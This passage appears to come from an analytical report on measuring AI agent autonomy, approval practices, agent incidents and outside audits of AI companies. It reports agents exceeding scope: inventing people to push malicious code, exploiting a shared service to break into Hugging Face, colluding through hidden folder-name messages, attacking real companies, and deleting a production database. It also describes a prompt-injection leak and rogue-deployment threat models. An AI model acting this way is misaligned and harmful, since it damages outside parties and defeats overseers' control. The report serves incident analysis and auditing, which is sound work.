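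Each installation also counts as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a hundred people install a server with one tool that reads files and three action tools that change them, but their agents only read files. The data would include 100 uses of the reading tool and 300 uses of the action tools, so action tools would make up 75% of counted use when their true share was zero.

Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers, with 13 accounting for 79% of the total in one of the two registries. Action tools made up only 36% of the tools published by February 2026, and their much larger share of downloads came mainly from popular tools for controlling browsers and computers. Their starting share is also uncertain, because there were only about 80,000 downloads in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary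 of the same research, puts the starting share at 24%.

I would still trust the direction.

Among tools published by registered companies, action tools' share of downloads rose even further over the same period, from 21% to 71%. Developers are clearly giving agents more tools that can act, but the 65% figure is a share of downloads and doesn't measure how much of what agents do is action.

### Payment tools

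Stein's main example of high-stakes use is payments, which the institute studied with the Bank of England. Claude sorted servers into those that only show payment information, those that create a payment request, those that pay through a company such as PayPal, and those that pay directly, for instance in cryptocurrency. The number of servers that can carry out payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

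That is a 34-fold increase, but the number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period. Payments therefore seem to have grown about as fast as everything else, although the comparison is between servers and tools. The absolute number still matters to a regulator, particularly because many of the new tools move cryptocurrency, which is hard to recover.

Public tools can also give early warning. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI followed with their own calendar tools in April and August 2025. But the existence of a payment server doesn't show that an agent has used it to pay anyone. The count also misses agents that pay through a browser, which they can do on any shop's checkout page. Stein accepts that counting tools will become less informative as general-purpose tools spread.

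### Nearly a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines tool calls rather than the tools themselves. The company randomly sampled 998,481 calls made in late 2025 and early 2026 through its public API, the interface other companies use to build products on its models. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 means that it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent was following explicit instructions. Anthropic then averaged the scores within groups of similar calls.

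| Group of calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Anthropic says the scores are useful only for comparing actions. Even then, it is odd that trading cryptocurrency scores barely higher for risk than sending meeting reminders. One possible reason is that some of the trades looked simulated, though Anthropic can't tell whether a trade really took place. Anthropic also believes that many of the attempts to steal data were security tests.

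Across the whole sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic's staff checked Claude's answers, Claude was nearly always right when it answered that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages reads human writing even though no human is directing it. The figure also leaves out some human involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

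If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, one million calls include 8,000 irreversible actions. Most of these are presumably fine, since people send emails to customers all day. If one in a hundred were a mistake, there would be 80 irreversible mistakes. The percentages also don't show whether a human was involved in these actions. Humans were apparently involved in 73% of calls, and the other 270,000 could include all 8,000 irreversible actions or none. An auditor who gets figures like these from a company should ask how many irreversible actions had no apparent human involvement.

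Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. If one coding agent edits files 500 times while ten payment agents each make one payment, the payment agents are 91% of the agents but make only 2% of the calls. This is probably part of the reason software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample.

### How both pictures can be true

Stein's 65% and Anthropic's 0.8% are compatible because they measure different things. Stein's figure is the share of installed tools that can change something, across public servers that work with many companies' models. Anthropic's is the share of calls that can't be undone, among its own customers. Editing a file is an action under Stein's definition, but it is usually reversible, so an agent could have mostly action tools and still rarely make a call that can't be undone.

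| Tool | Type | Calls in a week | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Perception | 600 | Changes nothing |
| Edit a file | Action | 392 | Usually |
| Send an email | Action | 8 | No |

Two of its three tools, or 67%, are action tools. Only 40% of its 1,000 calls are actions, and 0.8% are irreversible.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) labelled 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and put 21.5% in its least reversible class. That class includes any tool that sends content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message later. The labels are drafts. Sufi later rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and only 75 of the new ratings matched the original labels. Even so, as in the earlier measurement, irreversible tools are probably much more common than irreversible calls, because agents spend most of their time reading and editing.

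"Usually reversible" also needs careful interpretation. Waghmare and Sufi count a change as fully reversible only if the system has recorded the earlier state, the agent's account can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In their file tests, restoring a saved copy also erased work that somebody else had added since the agent's edit, so an edit may become harder to undo safely as time passes.

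### How long agents run and how people supervise them

Anthropic can't tell which individual API calls belong to the same job, but it can for Claude Code, its own coding agent. There it measured the length of each turn, which is how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, and the growth was in the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat from mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled within weeks and new users tend to give the agent smaller jobs.

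Run length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same job sooner. The rise in run length was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it.

The study also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

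That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption shows that somebody was watching at that moment. In the other 91% of turns, the user may have been watching closely or not at all. The share of API calls that appeared to involve a person was also lower on harder work, falling from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

The January figure for how often users chose automatic approval is already dated. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began running new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in a mode where an automatic check replaces most requests for approval, so many users no longer have to make that choice. Coding is also only one use of agents. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 products they studied can start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with nobody involved while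 the task runs.

### Approval without attention

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate doesn't show whether users read the requests carefully, because careful users would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe.

Anthropic used an experiment to separate the two explanations. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval. Still, the decline over a session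 is hard to explain unless people stopped reading the requests.

Many users no longer see permission requests. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists evidence that can help an auditor tell whether approval is only a formality: how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, what they see in the request, and the quality of a sample of their decisions. For example, an approver who accepts 300 payments in a row, each within two seconds, is probably not checking them. An auditor can also insert a faulty proposal, as Anthropic did, and block it before it takes effect.

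### Harm that builds up over several calls

Even an attentive approver can miss harm that is visible only across several calls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 agent systems and found that most ask for approval of one command or call at a time. Anthropic also scored calls one at a time in its API study.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the tool is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the raw rows the user wanted to withhold. Someone scoring only that last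 tool call would probably rate it low-risk.

Eighty volunteers each used one of four versions of the approval screen to decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43% | 90% |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 33% | 88% |
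| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be chance, since only 20 volunteers used each screen. Stating it didn't help with violations that depended on a link across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of those unsafe requests with each of the two screens that showed the most information. The volunteers were unpaid, and half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, which is surely far more than in normal work. The 55% is therefore not an estimate of how often real approvers fail, but it does show that a record of human approval is weak evidence of safety when the approver saw only the last step.

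### What organisations report about permissions and logs

Surveys cover private agents that public tool lists and one company's records leave out, but their results depend on what managers know and how the questions are worded. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a September survey by Syskit, a security governance firm. Syskit questioned 327 IT and security decision-makers responsible for Microsoft 365 at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. Only 43% said they had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing before deploying AI tools. Even if Syskit had chosen respondents at random, the margin of error for a sample of that size would be about five percentage points either way.

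*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reported on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, with commentary from an executive at Illumio, a security company. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran a survey on similar topics. Its figures are second-hand here, from AsiaAI.FYI's *AI Agent Risks* (September 2026), which took them from another news site. In all three surveys, respondents sounded more confident on broad questions than their answers to specific ones justified.

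| Survey | Broad claim | More specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Syskit, September 2026 | 91% are confident they can see which agents are active and what they can reach | 22% have a formal policy on what agents may access |
| Syskit, September 2026 | 83% know exactly who can access sensitive data | 4% could produce a complete access report within an hour |
| Zorz, October 2026 | 84% have visibility into how AI systems access data | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
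| EMA, September 2026 | 94% are confident that agents stay within scope | 46% can't fully track the past 30 days |

The pairs don't strictly contradict each other. A company can know what its agents reach without having a written policy, and few auditors need a report within the hour. The gap between 84% and 49% is more informative because both answers concern what the company can see. An auditor who asks whether a company logs its agents' actions will probably be told yes, so the auditor should instead pick one action from last month and ask for its complete record.

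Syskit found that 90% of organisations had experienced or suspected a security incident, while 39% had confirmed one. Syskit had asked whether they had "experienced a security incident or data exposure event in the past 2 years" because of wrong settings or excessive access in Microsoft 365. The question didn't mention AI agents, so neither figure measures harm by agents.

Surveys of organisations also count organisations rather than calls. In the survey that Zorz describes, 70% of respondents said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers surveyed in November said their AI can act on its own. Both results are compatible with humans being involved in 73% of calls, because an organisation can answer yes even if it lets only one agent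 take one kind of action alone.

Survey respondents can only report the agents they know about. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, describes a November report by Nudge Security on agents that employees build inside sales software and project trackers. These agents often run on an employee's own credentials and fall outside the company's usual device and identity controls. They may be missing from the company's survey answers and from every public list of tools. An auditor is more likely to find them by searching those applications for automations and asking the employees who built them what each one does.

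## Incidents in which agents went beyond their intended scope

When an agent causes trouble, people investigate what limits it had and who chose them, which they rarely do when nothing goes wrong. Incident reports are therefore good evidence of how organisations set an agent's scope, but they don't reliably show how often agents exceed it.

Two failures can let an agent exceed its scope. One is excessive permission, where the agent does something its setup allows but nobody meant it to do. The other is failed isolation, where the agent gets past a barrier. If the billing agent deletes records with its old login, the permission was excessive. If it has a read-only login but deletes them through a flaw in the database, the isolation failed. Excessive permission calls for narrower access, while failed isolation calls for better barriers, preferably several.

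### An internet connection left open on purpose

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI models can attack computer networks. It used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a hidden piece of data for the agent to find. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran seven models a total of 122 times on two ranges. They gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. They also switched off developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity, because these would have hidden what the models could do.

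In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

Most of the 19 actions were part of a single Mythos 5 agent's long effort to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. The agent invented people to vouch for the code and pressured the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

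AISI had given the agents access to the whole internet, meaning them to use it for downloading tools, so they didn't break through any barrier to do this. According to OpenAI (2026), the task prompt listed the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't. It had no rules about the open internet, and AISI explains that such rules hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

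AISI staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models. AISI concludes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. This is probably the most useful finding for auditors, because the permission hadn't changed. An auditor who compared the agent's inventory with an older one would have found a new model name and the same internet access. The incident is a real example of a better model adding risk without wider access, whereas Anthropic's earlier examples were hypothetical.

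AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, and it now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Other organisations could record which model they approved each permission for, and ask for a new approval when the model changes.

Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open network and missing filters. That is a fair criticism of the setup, but access can't fully explain the attacks, since five models had the same internet access and stayed within scope. The task may also have contributed, because in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, though some agents broke them even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

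### A sandbox that did not hold

The incident that OpenAI disclosed the same month was mainly a failure of isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking skills in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. The agents could reach Artifactory, a shared service that supplied software packages and could download from the internet. They found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to connect to the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for a way to pass their test.

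The agents were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task but carried on, while others refused to take part.

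Excessive permissions also contributed. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had started leaving each other notes in Artifactory in May. They used a login that OpenAI had given to many of its test environments for installing packages, and they didn't need to exploit any flaw. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work and restricted requests in early July. Agents then began putting messages in folder names, which Wijk and colleagues say required only the minimal permissions for installing packages. Narrower access didn't stop the messages because the service wasn't designed to keep its users apart.

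OpenAI had several warnings before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the test, but the on-call team advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashed Artifactory, and staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control |
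| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |

Monitoring picked up signs of the problem weeks before the attack, but the people who saw them didn't stop the tests permanently. The leaders who handled the July crash didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for, and the team would still have had to act on the alert.

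Impossible tasks were a factor here too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one ((0.93/198) / (0.07/700)). Many of the agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they got it, so the attack gained them nothing.

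This suggests that auditors could add a simple check to a controlled test by giving the agent a job it can't finish within its limits and seeing whether it stops. AISI and OpenAI learned by accident what their agents would do in that situation.

### A connection nobody knew about

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model attacked the real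 company. OpenAI reports a very similar case with its own models in Irregular's tests.

It is better to treat this incident as excessive permission that nobody had decided to grant, because the remedy is to check the connection rather than build a stronger sandbox. It looks like failed isolation because Anthropic thought the sandbox was sealed, but there was no barrier for the models to defeat. An inventory based on the prompt or on Anthropic's understanding with Irregular would have contained the same mistake.

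Anthropic made a similar distinction in July. It pointed out that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw while its own had used an open path, and it considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the models' behaviour. Besides the operational problem, it named two alignment problems: the models may have explained away evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

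The later account fits the evidence better. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. Only an unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Three models in three different scenarios are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

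The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse, because a model told that it has no internet access can mistake a real website for part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the network settings are wrong.

Anthropic also admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners to check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the task is solvable, and monitor each run live.

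### A live database deleted in nine seconds

Agents can exceed their scope during routine work as well as in hacking tests. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a commercial product, running on Claude Opus 4.6 and doing a routine job in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing changes), according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

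The agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Jer Crane, the company's founder, says in a passage quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* that the token also allowed every other operation at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, including deleting stored data. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token.

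The agent did not need approval to delete the database. Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's blog that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway's system treated the deletion like any other authenticated request. Crane and Railway have reasons to blame each other, so their agreement on these points makes the account fairly reliable.

Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, reports that the agent deleted PocketOS's backups together with its database. By Crane's account, Railway kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data. Railway eventually recovered apparently all of the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. PocketOS depended on Railway to undo the deletion, so an inventory should not have listed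 that action as reversible.

This was a case of excessive permission, much more ordinary than AISI's. A token limited to changing domains would have prevented the deletion. A confirmation step might have stopped it, and a separate backup or a 48-hour delay would have made it only a nuisance.

### What earlier checks could have found

| Case | Inventory | Test beforehand | Left to monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
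| AISI | Open internet access with no written limits, last judged acceptable for weaker models | A trial on a simulated internet, with a task the agent can't solve | Contact with real people and projects |
| OpenAI | A shared login, and a shared service with its own internet access | An escape attempt by the same models, which might have found the flaws | Agents working together and combining unknown flaws |
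| Anthropic | The open connection, but only if somebody checked the network itself | An attempt to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox | A model treating a real company as part of the exercise |
| PocketOS | A token that could delete data, if somebody searched the agent's files for credentials | A staging job with a harmless decoy token within reach | Very little, unless the monitor could block the command |

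The table relies on hindsight. A full inventory of OpenAI's research systems would have had so many rows that the package service might not have stood out. OpenAI had also tested and validated its sandbox before the incident without finding the flaws the agents later used. Of the four cases, OpenAI's is the strongest argument for monitoring that can stop a run, because no one can list unknown flaws in advance.

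At PocketOS, by contrast, an inventory would have been the main safeguard. A person watching the agent would have helped very little, because the whole sequence took about nine seconds. But a list of the agent's tools could easily have missed the token, which wasn't one of them. An auditor has to look for every credential the agent can read, including any that its tools don't use.

### Which incidents become known

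These cases came to light partly by luck. AISI noticed its incident because an agent used an anonymity network, which triggered a general security alert. A similar agent on an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed, and AISI is now reviewing its past evaluations. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company found it only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. So the cluster of reports in July and August 2026 may reflect a sudden increase in searching as much as in incidents.

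The public record also depends on which incidents are disclosed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of these involved both overreach and deception. Deceptive cases are more likely to be written up, so we can't conclude from this list that most overreach involves deception. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation and healthcare have formal systems for reporting near-misses as well as accidents. A similar system for agents could have included the notes that OpenAI's agents left in May, long before anyone outside the company had been harmed.

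Most incident reports also lack a count of the times nothing went wrong. Nobody has published how many coding agents could have used a powerful token that April but didn't. AISI and Anthropic do give totals, but their rates are hard to compare. AISI reported 10 in 122 runs, or about 1 in 12, and Anthropic reported 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI gave every agent internet access and included failed attempts in its count. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, and its review covered many different tests. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

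The test settings make it even harder to apply these rates to ordinary products. All three organisations had reduced the usual safeguards, and the tasks rewarded persistent attempts to break into systems. When OpenAI later reran its test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A company that uses agents for invoices or customer service should probably worry more about a forgotten token like the one at PocketOS than about a coordinated escape.

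## Outside reviews, from public documents to access inside companies

AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of the public accounts of their own incidents. An outside reviewer can check these accounts only as far as a company allows, and reviewers' access has ranged from reading a company's website to working at a desk in its office. A reviewer with more access can reach a better-informed conclusion, but that conclusion may be harder for others to check because companies keep much of the evidence confidential.

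### Thirty products, seen from outside

Staufer and colleagues built their index of 30 agents from public information: documentation, websites, demos, papers and governance documents. They opened accounts where they could to look at the products, but ran no tests. For each product, they filled in 45 fields in six categories: product overview, company and accountability, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, and safety and evaluation.

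Seven annotators divided the work by category instead of by product, so the same person judged, for example, the approval requirements of all 30 agents. Another annotator then reviewed every entry. The annotators found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields (2.7%) and settled them by discussion. They also had an AI model search the web for errors and gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 products. The low rate of discrepancies shows that the annotators agreed about what companies had published, but it doesn't show whether that information was true.

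They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%), including 135 of the 240 fields about safety (56%). If the 227 count covers all 135 of those safety fields, only about 8% of the other fields were empty. Companies had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for just four products.

A company may have a safeguard even if the field for it is empty. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they found nothing public, and "none" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. For a company choosing an agent, the empty fields are probably most useful as questions to send to the supplier. The index describes products as of the end of 2025, so some entries will have changed.

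The index also leaves out agents that companies use only internally. These include some of AI developers' most capable agents, and outsiders can learn about them only if the developer shares information.

### Reviewing a company's own argument

A developer can share its own risk assessment, as Anthropic did in August 2026. Its *Risk Report* argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer didn't intend. The first of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that the models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout without anyone having noticed. Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their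 behaviour.

METR staff reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so the conclusion may not hold for a more capable model.

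Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the methodology would detect a higher risk. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a method returns "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought low and high risk equally likely should be only 61% confident that the risk is low after a "low risk" result (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60)). If the method returned "low risk" for only 5% of high risks, that confidence could be 95%.

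Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. After seeing some non-public material, METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the claim, which is different from finding it false. A single verdict on "the safety case" can hide this difference, so it is better for auditors to give separate opinions on whether the conclusion is right and whether the company has shown it.

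### Inside four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and see the raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working out what to do). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR also drew on its own tests of public models and other published evidence.

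METR asked whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without anyone's knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. The same division works for an ordinary agent, such as the invoice agent with a command line.

| Part | METR's question | The same question about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
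| Means | What harmful actions could the agents take? | Can it use the bank key on its server to pay a stranger? |
| Motive | Might they attempt those actions? | Would it try to after reading a planted instruction, or when it gets stuck? |
| Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed, given the safeguards? | Would the bank's limit or a person stop the payment? |

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. This conclusion is about what could have happened and does not mean that any agent had started one. As in the October review, much of the reassurance came from the models' limits, which METR expected to weaken substantially within months.

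METR assessed whole companies and planned to do so again periodically, whether or not anyone had released a new model. An internal agent can do harm whether or not it is ever released, as OpenAI's did in July during tests. Even with equally capable models, one company could be riskier than another because it gives its agents far more access and checks them less. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a company's overall risk from one part of it, such as a model tested in isolation. However, customers can't use a company-wide assessment to decide whether a particular product is safe enough to buy.

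METR acknowledges that any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its non-public information. The company with the worst results would have the strongest reason to do so, and readers would never find out. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds. It explains that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. These pressures probably made the report milder and less detailed, but METR still published a main conclusion that was unflattering to all four companies.

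### A desk at Anthropic

Testing a company's internal safeguards requires still more access. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher worked at Anthropic for weeks, using the company's internal systems and playing the part of a misbehaving model to check how well Anthropic monitors its agents.

Anthropic announced an expansion of the arrangement on 15 October, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese-language news report. Six METR staff had begun to receive almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

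METR published two results of its high-access work on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then. This disagreement is useful because such a threshold is supposed to prompt action while the risk is still low.

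The public can't fully check these findings. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about research acceleration. The company's rights over publication, and how it used them, differed between the reviews.

| Review | Company's rights over publication | What readers missed |
|---|---|---|
| METR, four companies | Could leave silently or redact its own non-public information, but could not block the final report | Some supporting detail |
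| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Could veto the review or redact any part | Nothing redacted |
| METR, November | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had | Most of the best evidence |

Anthropic left only one review untouched, and it was the one the company could have blocked completely. This is probably because of how much each team had seen. A reviewer with access to internal systems can reveal many more secrets than one who has read a single report. A veto still matters even if the company never uses it, because readers see only the reviews that the company allows.

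METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. Other experts could have helped most with this sort of evidence. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a serious reason for anyone who worries about the pace of AI, but outsiders cannot tell whether each redaction served that purpose. METR's partial solution was a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Any auditor working under a confidentiality agreement could do the same.

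Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. For example, one of the eight claims in Anthropic's report is that catastrophic harm from a certain kind of misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and it is hard to imagine a test that could show this to be false. If investigators published concrete evidence, competitors could copy practices that work, outside scientists could join the discussion, and everybody could judge whether the investigators were any good. Readers need the evidence to make that judgment because a lenient evaluator and a rigorous one can both write "the risk is low".

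Other critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

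METR had already rejected Anthropic's reasoning in February, and it criticised the August report after Gyges wrote, so its staff can evidently disagree with people they know. But METR has its access because Anthropic chose to grant it, and Gyges is right that criticising the evidence a company has shared doesn't stop the company from sharing less next time.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader who sees "independently audited" needs to know how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most advanced models.

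| Level | What the auditor does | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | Best current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Conclusions about risk across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
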